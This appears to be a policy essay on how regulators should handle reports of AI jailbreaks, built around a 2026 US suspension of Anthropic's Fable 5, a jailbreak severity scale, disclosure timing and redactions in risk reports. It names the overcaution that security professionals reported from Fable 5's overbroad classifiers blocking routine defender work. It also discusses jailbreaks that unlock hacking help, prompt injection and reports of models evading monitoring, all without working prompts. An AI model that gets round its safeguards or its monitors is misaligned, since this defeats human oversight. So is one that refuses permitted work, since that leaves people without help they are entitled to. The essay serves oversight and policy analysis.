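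Moussouris also reports that the researchers used open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code with flaws they had planted. This limits what Anthropic's comparison can prove. If weaker models can find every flaw in the test, the test revealed no new danger, but the technique might still work on harder flaws that only Fable 5 could find. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos. To check this, a tester would have to try the technique on code whose flaws the weaker models miss.

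### The government's grounds

David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, gave the government's side in a post on X on 13 June. He said that a "highly credible trusted partner" had demonstrated the jailbreak, that it enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon", and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). According to Tom's Hardware, he also said that the government had acted "reluctantly" and wanted to lift the order once Anthropic patched the flaw.

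Other officials gave different reasons. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* quotes one who told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own national security systems. Officials also accused Anthropic of failing to honour a recent executive order on cybersecurity, although the testing framework in that order was voluntary. A patch would have met Sacks's condition but would not have strengthened government systems. Anthropic therefore couldn't tell from these statements what would end the suspension.

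Officials could reasonably take the report seriously. Anthropic itself had warned that this type of model was dangerous in the wrong hands, and the safeguards were the only difference between the public version and the restricted one. If a trusted company reports a way past such safeguards, officials can't simply accept the developer's assurance that it doesn't matter. But they should have tested the claim before acting, unless they had undisclosed evidence of an immediate threat.

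The legal basis for the order was also uncertain. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the letter cited a rule about military-intelligence uses by people from certain countries, including Russia and China, yet barred all foreign nationals. The letter did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. The essay also casts doubt on whether using a model over the internet counts as receiving an export, because the user gets only the model's answers, not the model itself. A legal technology company challenged the order in court on 23 June.

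Rozenshtein finds the legal argument plausible on its face, but notes that the House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access. The bill would probably have been unnecessary if existing law clearly covered such access. Regulators elsewhere should find out what powers they have to restrict a model before they need to use them.

### Facts that remain disputed or undisclosed

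| Question | Government's account | Anthropic's account, or that of people close to it | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| How serious was the bypass? | It enabled the operation of a cyber weapon | It was narrow and gave attackers nothing new | Whether it worked on harder flaws |
| Did Anthropic refuse to act? | It refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model | It disagreed that the finding justified a recall | Whether it refused a fix or only a withdrawal |
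| How much warning did it get? | Officials tried for hours to persuade it | The demand came without prior notice, followed by a 90-minute deadline | What officials told it before the letter |
| Did officials object to the launch beforehand? | They say Anthropic failed to honour the executive order | It told them several times and they did not object | Which officials knew, and what they had tested |
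| Why did the controls end? | Two weeks of joint work ensured "alignment" across the government | A new filter and closer cooperation resolved the matter | What conditions the government set |

Amazon's role is also unclear. A spokesperson said governments often ask the company for advice on security risks and that it doesn't share the details. The public doesn't know which other companies called, or whether those companies had found the bypass themselves or only heard about it.

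People also disagree about the government's motives. Anthropic was already in a dispute with the Pentagon, which had declared it a supply-chain risk after the company insisted on limits to military uses of its models. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order. Rozenshtein cites reports that the government did not plan similar controls on other models with comparable hacking abilities. But Wingrove and Metz report that OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the administration's request, which suggests that officials had wider concerns about such models. A published standard would have made the order easier to judge without guessing at motives.

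### Criticism of both sides

Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a process set out in law, with clear rules based on technical facts. It objected that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had given the company only verbal evidence. Transformer's article similarly calls the order arbitrary because it rested on no formal test or agreed threshold and came after customers had started using the model.

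Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* notes that the White House had chosen a voluntary review framework only ten days earlier. Christopher Padilla, who ran export administration under President George W. Bush, wrote on LinkedIn that the episode showed "the risks of ad hoc, transactional policymaking". The think tank CEPA says that the shutdown hurt people who defend computer systems and angered Europeans, while Chinese competitors gained ground.

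Security professionals complained that Anthropic's Fable 5 blocked much of their routine work even before the suspension. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that developers in general have reason to understate the severity of jailbreaks. They also suggest that government pressure led Anthropic to open its less secretive channel for reporting jailbreaks that enable hacking.

Anthropic's claims about its earlier testing also need careful reading. It said testers had attacked Fable 5 for thousands of hours without finding a universal jailbreak. But the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a US think tank, notes in *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) that, according to Anthropic's documentation, the UK's AISI developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer agent tasks within days. Both claims can be true if AISI's jailbreak wasn't universal. A regulator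 would learn more from the list of successful attacks than from the total hours of testing.

### The new filter and what it cost

To get Fable 5 back online, Anthropic trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases. CyberScoop reports 99.9 per cent, but that figure does not appear in Anthropic's post.

When the classifier blocks a request, the user gets a notice and an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Anthropic says Opus 4.8 can find the same flaws and write the same demonstration. If so, the technique posed very little danger for the new filter to remove. The filter was worthwhile if the technique could have done more on harder code, but in that case Anthropic's comparison was an inadequate test.

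Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, so that an attacker who gets slightly past the boundary still can't reach anything dangerous. Fable 5 launched with a much wider "safety margin", as Anthropic calls it, than earlier models, and the new filter flags even more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Moussouris had predicted that any fix for the behaviour would weaken the model for defenders. She was probably too pessimistic about whether Anthropic could block the technique, but right that doing so would have a downside. After the models returned, she criticised "trigger-happy guardrails" that stop defenders from finding flaws.

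According to Anthropic, researchers at CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* also reports that CAISI verified the 99 per cent figure, but Anthropic does not claim this in its post. If CAISI did rate the old safeguards that highly, its review is as much a reason to question the suspension as to end it. FAR.AI's tests in July, which Fable 5 withstood, are more independent evidence, but they came after the new filter was added and can't show how good the old safeguards were.

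Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards, prompt notice of significant jailbreaks, and computing power for its tests. Having the safeguards as well as the model lets officials practise reproducing attacks before a launch.

### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

In early July, Anthropic published a draft scale for rating jailbreaks that unlock help with hacking. It worked on the draft with partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale has five levels: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. If "several" meant five, a critical jailbreak would be 125 times as serious as a low one, so averaging the levels of different findings would be misleading.

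The person rating a jailbreak scores it on four measures:

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond tools that are already available. The top score of 4 is for results at the level of a human expert, or that greatly speed up experts, with severe consequences if misused.
- Breadth is how many different targets or types of attack the technique works on. A technique that works on only one flaw scores zero.
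- Ease of weaponisation is how little effort and skill someone who already knows the technique needs to turn it into a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique. One that is already public gets full marks, while one that took months of specialist work, or that a trusted person is keeping confidential, scores zero.

Raters then add the four scores to get a provisional level. But if capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, no matter how easy or well known it is. Raters can raise the provisional level but not lower it. They might raise it if the jailbreak has revealed a critical flaw in widely used software, if no quick fix exists, or if it becomes more dangerous in combination with another jailbreak.

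Two invented cases show how this works. In the mild case, someone posts a prompt on a forum that gets a coding assistant to point out a textbook flaw in a practice website. Free scanning tools find the same flaw. In the severe case, someone posts a single prompt that gets a leading model to write working attacks on many kinds of software, including some that hospitals and banks use. These attacks are good enough to help expert hackers work much faster.

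| Measure | Mild case | Severe case |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 0, because free tools do the same | 4, because even experts work much faster |
| Breadth | Not scored | Full marks, because it works on many kinds of target |
| Ease of weaponisation | Not scored | Full marks, because one message is enough |
| Discoverability | Not scored | Full marks, because it is public |
| Result | CJS-0 | CJS-4 |

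Anthropic rates similar examples the same way. According to *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026), it assigns CJS-4 to a public prompt that disables a model's safety behaviour across many offensive tasks, and CJS-0 to an attack found in common tutorials.

A jailbreak's level can change even if the model's behaviour doesn't. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw just before then would have given attackers a large advantage. Today every scanner detects it, so the same jailbreak would be CJS-0.

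### Problems with the scale

Officials would have known from the scale which test to run first, but the scale would not have settled the argument over Fable 5. If other models could do everything the technique made possible, as Anthropic says, capability gain was zero and the jailbreak was CJS-0. If the technique enabled a cyber weapon, as Sacks said, the jailbreak could have ranked much higher. Anthropic and Sacks disagreed about capability gain, the scale's first measure, and a scoring formula can't replace a test of what the technique could do.

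Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter, compares the scale with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates ordinary software flaws from 0 to 10. It warns that people will doubt the credibility of a scale owned by the companies whose models it rates, much as they would if software vendors scored their own flaws. Its author would prefer the scale to belong to a body such as OWASP, a non-profit security organisation, and is a founding member of an OWASP project that is developing a scoring system for AI flaws. The author therefore also has an interest in who owns the scale, but the objection is sound, because a capability gain of zero ends the scoring, so a developer that runs the comparison with other models can largely determine the result.

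Resilient Cyber also objects that the scale ignores where the model is used. A jailbreak of a customer service chatbot is much less dangerous than the same jailbreak of an agent that can change a company's live systems. CVSS has a similar weakness, and the US government's cybersecurity agency recently stopped using CVSS scores to set repair deadlines for federal agencies. It now uses a method that also considers factors such as whether attackers are exploiting the flaw. A regulator could use a CJS level to compare techniques, but should look at what each product can access and who uses it before choosing a response.

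The scale covers only hacking. Barton-Cooper and Gleave support it but want developers to create equivalents for other catastrophic risks. Those equivalents would need different measures. A jailbreak that gets an answer to only one question about a pathogen would score low on breadth, yet that answer could be enough to do great harm. Fraud and prompt injection would also need their own measures, since the damage may depend more on what a system can pay or disclose than on its knowledge.

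Another weakness comes from measuring capability gain against whatever else is available. If five companies' models all give the same dangerous help, a new jailbreak of any one of them adds little and scores low. Each company can then fairly say that fixing its own model would make no difference. A regulator who finds this should treat it as one shared problem and set all five companies the same deadline.

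### What CNAS proposes

On 26 June, while Fable 5 was still offline, CNAS proposed a permanent government process for jailbreak reports, run by CAISI and the National Security Agency. They would take in reports, reproduce each attack and its variants, test it on other companies' models, rate its severity, share the findings within government, and decide what to disclose. They would also meet developers every month to find out whether attackers or defenders have the advantage.

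CNAS has good reason to want such regular meetings. In January 2026, by its account, Anthropic's defences withstood over 1,700 hours of attacks without a universal jailbreak. A stronger automated method appeared in February, and in April AISI broke GPT-5.5's defences in six hours. An official relying on January's results would have had badly outdated information by the time Fable 5 launched.

CNAS would rate a jailbreak's severity on four measures. Universality is the range of requests it works on. Depth is whether it works in a single exchange, a longer conversation or an agent's extended task. The third measure is what it unlocks, which can range from material that is already available to otherwise unavailable abilities that could cause severe harm. Diffusion is how many people can obtain or reproduce the jailbreak.

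Depth is a useful addition to the developers' scale, because an attack that gets only one answer may not help much in a long hacking operation. CNAS doesn't say how to combine its measures, so two officials could rate the same facts differently. A sensible compromise would be for a public body to do the rating, using the developers' more detailed scoring with depth added.

CNAS lists four responses, from weakest to strongest: patching the jailbreak, correcting the safeguards more broadly, limiting access to people with verified identities, and cutting off public access. The government can also help protect likely targets, for example by strengthening the systems that attackers could reach with the abilities the jailbreak unlocked.

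### Reproduce the attack, then compare it

The CNAS proposals and the mistakes of June suggest that a regulator should start by reproducing the attack, because a report may be wrong, exaggerated or out of date. The regulator needs the full method and the exact version of the product, and the developer should get the same evidence at the same time. Independent testers then try the technique on the live product, repeat it enough times to see how reliable it is, and record what they obtained. This need not take long when they already have the method.

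The testers should then try the same tasks with other companies' models, open-weight models and ordinary security tools. They need some tasks that the weaker models can't do, to find out whether the bypass releases the stronger model's full ability. If they use only easy tasks, every model will look equally dangerous. As a control, they can run the hard tasks on a version of the stronger model with its safeguards off. If that version succeeds and the jailbroken one fails, the bypass probably releases only part of the model's ability.

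Until then, the regulator can't rate severity with any confidence. The rating should include the range of plausible answers. If two testers rate a jailbreak CJS-1 and a third rates it CJS-3, the regulator should find out which measure they disagree about and test it again. It should also rate the jailbreak again if the technique leaks, because a secret method's discoverability score rises from zero to the maximum when the method becomes public.

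How long the regulator can spend on these steps depends on how many people know the technique. If one trusted company has found it and kept it confidential, two days of testing probably adds little risk. If it is spreading on social media, the regulator may have to impose a temporary measure within hours and test the technique afterwards. For Fable 5, officials knew of at least six companies worried about the model, but the public doesn't know how many people could carry out the attack.

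### Choose the narrowest measure that works

| What the tests find | Response | When it ends |
|---|---|---|
| No gain over tools already available | Record the report and leave the fix to the developer | Nothing to lift |
| A small gain on a few tasks, hard to reproduce | Set a deadline for a fix and keep the product available | When testers confirm that the technique and close variants fail |
| A serious gain on several tasks, not yet public | Switch off the affected function, or limit it to verified users | When testers confirm a fix |
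| A severe gain, already public, with no quick fix | Suspend public access and warn likely targets | When a fix passes testing, or a narrower measure becomes enough |

The June order was poorly matched to the danger. The technique could have been just as useful to an American criminal as to a foreign one, yet the order was based on nationality. It also cut off Mythos 5, which only selected defenders could use and which had fewer safeguards to bypass. As Rozenshtein points out, barring foreign employees could also have kept out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

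A narrower measure might have worked. Anthropic already had Opus 4.8 answer the requests that Fable 5's classifiers blocked. The government could have asked Anthropic to send all programming requests to Opus 4.8 until a better filter was ready. Recognising programming is much easier than recognising malicious intent, so the bypass would probably have been harder to use. Programmers would have lost Fable 5 for a while, but people using it to translate or to plan a budget would have kept it. This might not have been enough for a severe jailbreak, but neither side has published evidence that the reported one was severe.

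Regulators should keep the option of suspending public access to a model, because a developer may refuse to cooperate or a jailbreak may be too broad to stop by switching off a single function. But suspension works only if the developer hosts the model. For an open-weight model, the regulator would have to rely on filters at hosting companies and warnings to likely targets.

### State what will end the measure, and why it began

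A restriction should come with a written condition for lifting it. Officials disagreed in public about what would end the Fable 5 order, and when the government partly relaxed it on 26 June, Wingrove and Metz still couldn't establish what Anthropic had been required to do. An order might read:

> The developer must limit the affected function to verified users until an independent tester confirms that the reported technique and its close variants each fail in at least 99 of 100 attempts. The tester must also report how many legitimate requests the fix blocks. This order ends after 14 days unless the regulator renews it and gives written reasons.

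The expiry date pressures the regulator to finish its tests, and the report on legitimate requests makes it harder to overlook how the fix affects them. The condition for ending the order should cover only the reported technique and its variants, because an order that lasted until nobody could jailbreak the model at all might never end.

The regulator should write down its reasons even when it can't publish them. The record should include who reported the bypass and what interest they had, who ran which tests, how the technique was rated, and why milder measures would not have been enough. A court can then review the decision, possibly in private, and officials can compare it with later cases. If they later leave a rival's model online after a similar report, they should be able to use the two records to explain the difference.

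## What to publish and what to keep confidential

Regulators can more easily decide what to publish from the record of a decision like the Fable 5 suspension if they consider each item separately. They can usually announce that a jailbreak existed without helping anyone repeat it, but publishing the prompt could let thousands of people use it within an hour.

### The case for openness

Many of the people who need to know about a flaw in a model work outside the company that makes it. A bank that uses a model to sort customers' emails can remove the model's power to move money, but only if somebody tells the bank that hidden instructions work against the model. Buyers also need test results to compare products. If a $58 search finds a jailbreak for one model but fails against a competitor's, publishing both results would help a hospital choose between them and give the company with the weaker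 model a reason to improve it.

Published evidence also lets outsiders check a developer's conclusions. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of auditing AI companies is premature, because companies rarely make standardised claims that an auditor could confirm or refute, and there is no agreed way to measure the risk of losing control of an AI system. An aircraft inspector's certificate is useful because engineers broadly agree on what to inspect. When experts disagree about what a result means, readers who see only the verdict have to trust whoever reached it. Methods for testing jailbreaks are more mature than methods for measuring loss-of-control risk, but a safety case for safeguards also depends heavily on expert judgement.

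Secrecy also protects weak products. If nobody may report how long safeguards last, a company whose safeguards fail in ten minutes benefits most, because it can keep calling them "robust" and its customers have no evidence to the contrary.

### The case for restriction

A jailbreak is often just text, so anyone who can copy and paste can use it. It may also work on other companies' models, whose developers have had no warning. If a model is open-weight, its developer can't fix the copies people have already downloaded.

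Some results are sensitive even when the attack prompts are left out. If a regulator names the weakest model, attackers know where to start, and if it publishes a set of test questions, developers can train their next model to pass them. Publishing too much is also harder to correct than withholding too much, because a regulator can release more results later but can't take back a working attack.

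### How well the premises hold

In 1883, the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should remain safe even if the enemy learns how it works, as long as the key stays secret. AI safeguards don't meet that standard. For example, an automated attack by Nasr and colleagues beat one defence somewhat more often when it had details of how the defence worked. Keeping those details secret therefore gives a little protection, but that is a poor reason to withhold the defence's test results.

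Hiding an unfixed attack is easier to justify, although companies may take longer to fix flaws that the public doesn't know about. In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (2010), Arora, Krishnan and colleagues found that disclosure made vendors of ordinary software nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment.

Suppose five attackers know about a jailbreak that the developer would take 30 days to fix without outside pressure. That gives them a total of 150 attacker-days of use. Immediate publication might cut the repair time to 12 days but raise the number of attackers to 500, for a total of 6,000 attacker-days. A private report with a firm publication date keeps the number at five, and if the deadline hurries the developer as much as publication would, the total falls to 60. This is the basic argument for coordinated disclosure,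 and it works only when the developer can produce a fix.

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), Shevlane and Dafoe accept that disclosing software flaws often helps defenders more than attackers, but warn against assuming the same for AI research. In their view, the balance depends on whether attackers would have got the knowledge anyway, how well each side can use it, whether a good solution exists, and how easily that solution can reach everyone who needs it.

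The answers to these questions depend on the product. A developer that hosts its own model can protect every user with one update, so publishing after the fix helps defenders. Prompt injection is harder, because thousands of businesses may have to limit what their own agents can do. They need early warning of the danger, but not the prompt itself. With an open-weight model, publishing a new attack method mostly helps attackers, but withholding one that is already widely known, such as cheap fine-tuning to remove refusals, achieves little.

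Attacks sometimes transfer between models. In the Gray Swan competition, attacks on one agent often worked on others. But in FAR.AI's tests, the techniques that often worked on two of the models never worked on the other two. Until someone has checked, a regulator should assume that a new jailbreak may affect several companies, so it should warn them before telling the public.

The argument for openness also has a weak premise. Published success rates can mislead buyers if the tests differed. Developers can also learn about their flaws without publication, as OpenAI did when AISI privately reported more than a dozen weaknesses in its biological safeguards. Publication matters more to customers, competitors and anyone checking whether the developer acted.

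### Who should get what, and when

The table gives defaults for a jailbreak or prompt injection in a named product. "After the fix" means after testers confirm that the attack and its close variants fail, or 90 days after the developer receives the report, whichever comes first.

| Item | Developer | Other affected developers | Regulator | Vetted researchers | Customers | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
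| That a flaw exists | At once | At once | At once | At once if they can help, otherwise after the fix | At once if they can protect themselves, otherwise after the fix | After the fix |
| Severity | At once | At once | At once | With the notice of the flaw | With the notice of the flaw | After the fix |
| Effort the attack took | At once | At once | At once | After the fix | After the fix | After the fix |
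| Time to fix | Has it already | After the fix | Weekly until fixed | After the fix | After the fix | After the fix |
| Test method | At once | At once | At once | After the fix | Outline after the fix | Outline after the fix; details reviewed after 12 months |
| Prompts | At once | At once, for checking their own models | On request, in secure storage | Only after a confirmed fix, on a secure system | Withhold | Withhold; review after 12 months |
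| Harmful outputs | Redacted sample | Withhold | Redacted sample; specialists may see more | Only if needed for grading | Withhold | Withhold |

The model's developer receives the jailbreak prompts first because it can repair the flaw. Other affected developers need the prompts to test their own models. The sender can often replace the dangerous request with a milder forbidden one, because a jailbreak that works on the milder request still shows the recipient that its model is vulnerable.

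The regulator needs to know immediately how severe an attack is, but it may not need the prompts. A small agency that stores working jailbreaks for ten companies becomes an attractive target for thieves, and the copies serve little purpose unless its staff are going to reproduce the attacks. Harmful outputs need even more care, because a complete answer about a pathogen is dangerous wherever it is stored. A redacted sample is normally enough to show that the attack worked.

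Vetted researchers should get the method and the prompts before the public does, so that they can test whether a fix holds. If a few of them are also needed to find a fix, the regulator can make an exception for them and record why.

Customers should get an early warning only if they can do something useful with it, such as switching off an agent's access to email. A notice to thousands of businesses will leak, so it should include what to switch off but not how the attack works. The same applies to cars and medical devices, whose owners may need to stop using a function while the manufacturer tests an update.

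Once a flaw is fixed, the public should learn how severe it was, how much effort the attack took and how long the fix took. Revealing before the fix that an attack took only ten minutes would encourage people to look for it, but afterwards that figure is useful to buyers. The time to fix shows whether the developer is good at repairs, which buyers can't infer from the number of flaws alone. A company that blocks each of ten jailbreaks within a day may be safer than one that takes three months to block its only jailbreak.

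The 90-day limit stops a slow developer from delaying publication forever. For an open-weight model, it will often be the only limit that applies, because no complete fix is coming. When the limit expires, the public should learn that the flaw exists and how serious it is, while the method's details and the prompts stay confidential unless they are already circulating. The regulator may need to extend the limit for a flaw that could help someone cause mass casualties, but it should do so for a fixed period and disclose that it has withheld something.

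The 90-day disclosure deadline is a convention borrowed from software, and no experiment shows that it is the best deadline for jailbreaks. A regulator could shorten it for hosted chatbots if their developers regularly finish repairs within a week.

### Official results without names

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* mostly fits the last column of the table. It disclosed that experts took about 40 times as long to break one leading system as another, but withheld the prompts and the details of AISI's high-risk tasks. It departs from the table by also leaving out the models' names.

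Because the companies aren't named, a hospital can't use the 40-fold difference to choose a supplier, and the company with the weaker safeguards faces no consequences for them.

Publishing the names would have helped attackers only a little, because an attacker can try a public jailbreak on five chatbots in an afternoon and find out which is weakest. FAR.AI published named results with costs, and nobody can work out an attack from "$58 for Grok 4.5".

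AISI's stronger reason for caution is that it needs companies' permission to access their models. If a bad result led to an embarrassing headline, a developer might refuse access next time, leaving AISI with no result to publish. Companies don't always insist on anonymity. For example, OpenAI's own system card describes how AISI broke GPT-5.5's defences in six hours. But if each company decides when its name appears, readers can't be sure they are seeing a fair selection of results.

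Withholding developers' names is a reasonable compromise for a tester without legal powers, but a regulator that can demand access doesn't have that justification. AISI could improve the compromise by agreeing with developers before each test to publish their names after 12 months, or once a new model has replaced the one tested. Fixed labels such as "Developer A" would show trends for each company sooner, though there are so few leading developers that readers might guess who A is from the release dates.

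### The instruction to CAISI

In the week that Anthropic released Fable 5, the Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that Trump administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models. The pause was to last while the government implemented the president's order of 2 June, and it came amid concern that advanced models could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. CAISI was expected to keep testing models and sharing its findings within the government. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the story.

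A White House spokeswoman neither confirmed nor denied the instruction, telling the Journal that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda. Later reports support the claim that it was given. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported on 8 November that the centre had stopped publishing its research and had no permanent leader. By then the "pause" had lasted five months.

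According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75*, the order of 2 June also divided responsibility for the main testing work among national security bodies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), instead of giving CAISI the central role. It reportedly did so because some officials wanted traditional security agencies in charge.

Security is a legitimate reason to keep some of CAISI's information confidential. A detailed account of how a model broke into a power company's network could help an attacker, and the questions in a weapons test should stay secret. But a blanket pause also withholds severity ratings and product comparisons, which the table lists for release. Buyers learned from CAISI's DeepSeek evaluation, for example, that a common jailbreak worked far more often on DeepSeek's models than on American ones. That comparison is much more useful to a company choosing a model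 than to an attacker.

Members of both parties have objected to the instruction. *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026) reproduces a letter in which Budd, a Republican, praised the DeepSeek findings and asked the administration to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible". He supported the NSA's involvement and wanted it to work with CAISI. In August, the Democratic congressman Ro Khanna (2026) asked the Commerce Department to justify three reported actions: the removal of two of CAISI's leaders, the removal of documents about its testing agreements with companies, and the block on its model assessments. He also complained that CAISI was withholding findings about Chinese models, which are hard to describe as American trade secrets.

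Another problem, which Budd's letter mentions, is that a developer might not see the government's results for its own model. The June order calls for a classified process to measure models' hacking ability and lets the NSA's director decide when to share the assessments with AI developers and researchers. The results measure capability, so they may not reveal a flaw that needs fixing, but a developer needs to know how dangerous its model is to judge how strong the safeguards should be. The table's default of telling the developer at once should apply here unless the government suspects the developer.

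The voluntary testing framework that followed in August is also secret. According to Semafor, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen its details before a White House briefing, and companies that missed the briefing could struggle to decide whether to take part. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the framework had been completed but not published. Protect Democracy, a non-profit, sued for the records and received 132 pages, but Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found nearly everything of substance redacted. The group's lead lawyer called such secrecy "fertile ground for corruption and autocratic abuse". The administration agreed in September to produce documents but later declined to hand over the key ones, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information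 on AI Testing Framework*.

The government should publish its testing framework but keep the test questions confidential, so that companies can't prepare for those specific questions. Publishing the framework's criteria would tell companies what the government expects and let outsiders notice if officials apply them more leniently to companies they favor.

PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that staff at the centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. Officials with a political interest in a result shouldn't be the only people deciding whether the public sees it. A better instruction would have listed the items to withhold, given a reason for each and expired on a set date unless somebody outside the White House agreed to renew it.

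### METR's October review

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August with redactions, rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as low. (A misaligned model pursues aims its developer didn't intend.) A long appendix describes how the company monitors its models and includes a section on the monitoring's limitations. A reader could reasonably think this account was complete.

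Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed the internal version for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

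This was one fairly light review, based only on the internal report, and the public doesn't know what the examples were or how much weaker they made the monitoring look. But the omissions matter because they made a safeguard appear better than it was, and outsiders found out only because a reviewer had read the internal report and could say so. Anthropic deserves some credit for not vetoing the review or redacting any of it, as it had the right to do, but a system that depends on such restraint will fail with a less cooperative company.

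The review concerned the models' own conduct, but the table's guidance still makes sense. If an example shows how a model avoided monitoring, the method should stay confidential until the gap is fixed, because future models, as well as people, may learn from published text. After the fix, the gap's existence and severity should become public. Anthropic could have written, for instance, that its monitors had missed some serious cases and that it was withholding the details.

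### How redaction works and how companies can abuse it

Transparency laws usually let a developer remove trade secrets and information that would endanger security. California's SB 53 allows both kinds of redaction, but the developer must describe and justify what it removed, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the full text for five years.

A trade secret is, roughly, information that its owner has tried to keep secret and that is valuable because competitors don't have it. A training method clearly fits this definition. A bad test result fits less well, because competitors couldn't use it to build a better model, and keeping it secret helps the company mainly by hiding it from customers. A security exemption should likewise cover details that would help an attacker, but not the fact that an attack succeeded.

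A company can withhold the same information for both public safety and commercial advantage, which makes its reasons hard to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and described its redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". The redactions may protect the public from a faster AI race and also protect Anthropic from its competitors, and an outsider can't tell which motive was stronger.

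Even an honest summary can change the meaning. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's public report put the gain in research speed from AI at less than twofold, while the private version gave a central estimate of just under 2. The company thought this was probably an overestimate but found it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. The public sentence was defensible, but it left out the uncertainty that a regulator would most want to know about.

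Other abuses are easier to spot. Suppose a developer tests ten kinds of attack. Nine succeed 1 per cent of the time, and one succeeds 60 per cent of the time. If the developer removes the tenth "for security reasons" and publishes an average of 1 per cent, every published number is accurate, but the average across all ten is 6.9 per cent. The developer could safely have included the tenth result without describing the attack method. A company can also redact the number of attempts, which makes a success rate impossible to interpret, or redact so much that nobody can tell what kind of information is missing.

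### A full version and an independent check

A regulator can reduce these abuses by requiring two versions of each report and having somebody compare them:

The developer must give the regulator the complete report and publish a redacted version. For each redaction, the public version must give the legal ground, the kind of information removed and a date for reviewing the redaction. An independent reviewer who has read both versions must state publicly whether the redacted material would change a reasonable reader's conclusions.

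METR has already reviewed material withheld from public reports. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic provided both the redacted and unredacted drafts. For a later sabotage report, METR saw five passages that the public version omitted. Its report on four companies opens with a short statement that, except where noted, METR knew of no further redacted information that was important to its conclusions. Such a statement is quick to understand and reveals no confidential information.

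In the November assessment, METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether the findings depended on it. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Some of the redacted material was hard to describe without revealing it. For such material, a regulator could let the reviewer say only whether it makes the risk look higher or lower.

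The November terms were better for the evaluator than October's. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026), a Japanese news article, reports that in October Anthropic began giving six METR staff nearly the same access as its own risk team, without keeping a veto over publication of their analysis. Yet Anthropic redacted a great deal in November and nothing from the October review, when it had a veto. The November subject, the speed of research, is more commercially sensitive than October's, and reviewers with deeper access see more that a company wants to hide. A regulator should therefore expect more redactions as access improves, and judge the arrangement by whether readers learn how the redactions affect the conclusions.

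An outside check can be worthwhile even when it doesn't change the overall verdict. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A regulator that knew only that the risks were low would have had less reason to prepare.

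The regulator should choose the reviewer and settle disputes, so that the check works even when a developer is uncooperative. If the reviewer objects to a redaction, the developer could have ten working days to defend it, after which the regulator decides. American courts can already make a government agency list each passage it has withheld and explain why, and a judge can read the passages in private if the explanation is unconvincing. The developer should be able to appeal before anything is published, because a secret released by mistake can't be made confidential again.

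Redactions should also expire. One made for security can end when testers confirm the fix, unless the passage contains prompts or harmful outputs. One protecting a trade secret might last two years, by which time competitors will probably have found the method themselves or moved on. To prevent quiet editing, the developer can publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the full version on the first day. This short code reveals nothing about the text but would no longer match if anyone changed a single word.

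A reviewer who compares the public and internal versions of a report can find what the developer removed for publication, but not what it left out of both. The October reviewers relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report. For the most dangerous models, the regulator should therefore let the reviewer take a random sample of the original test records and interview the staff who produced them.
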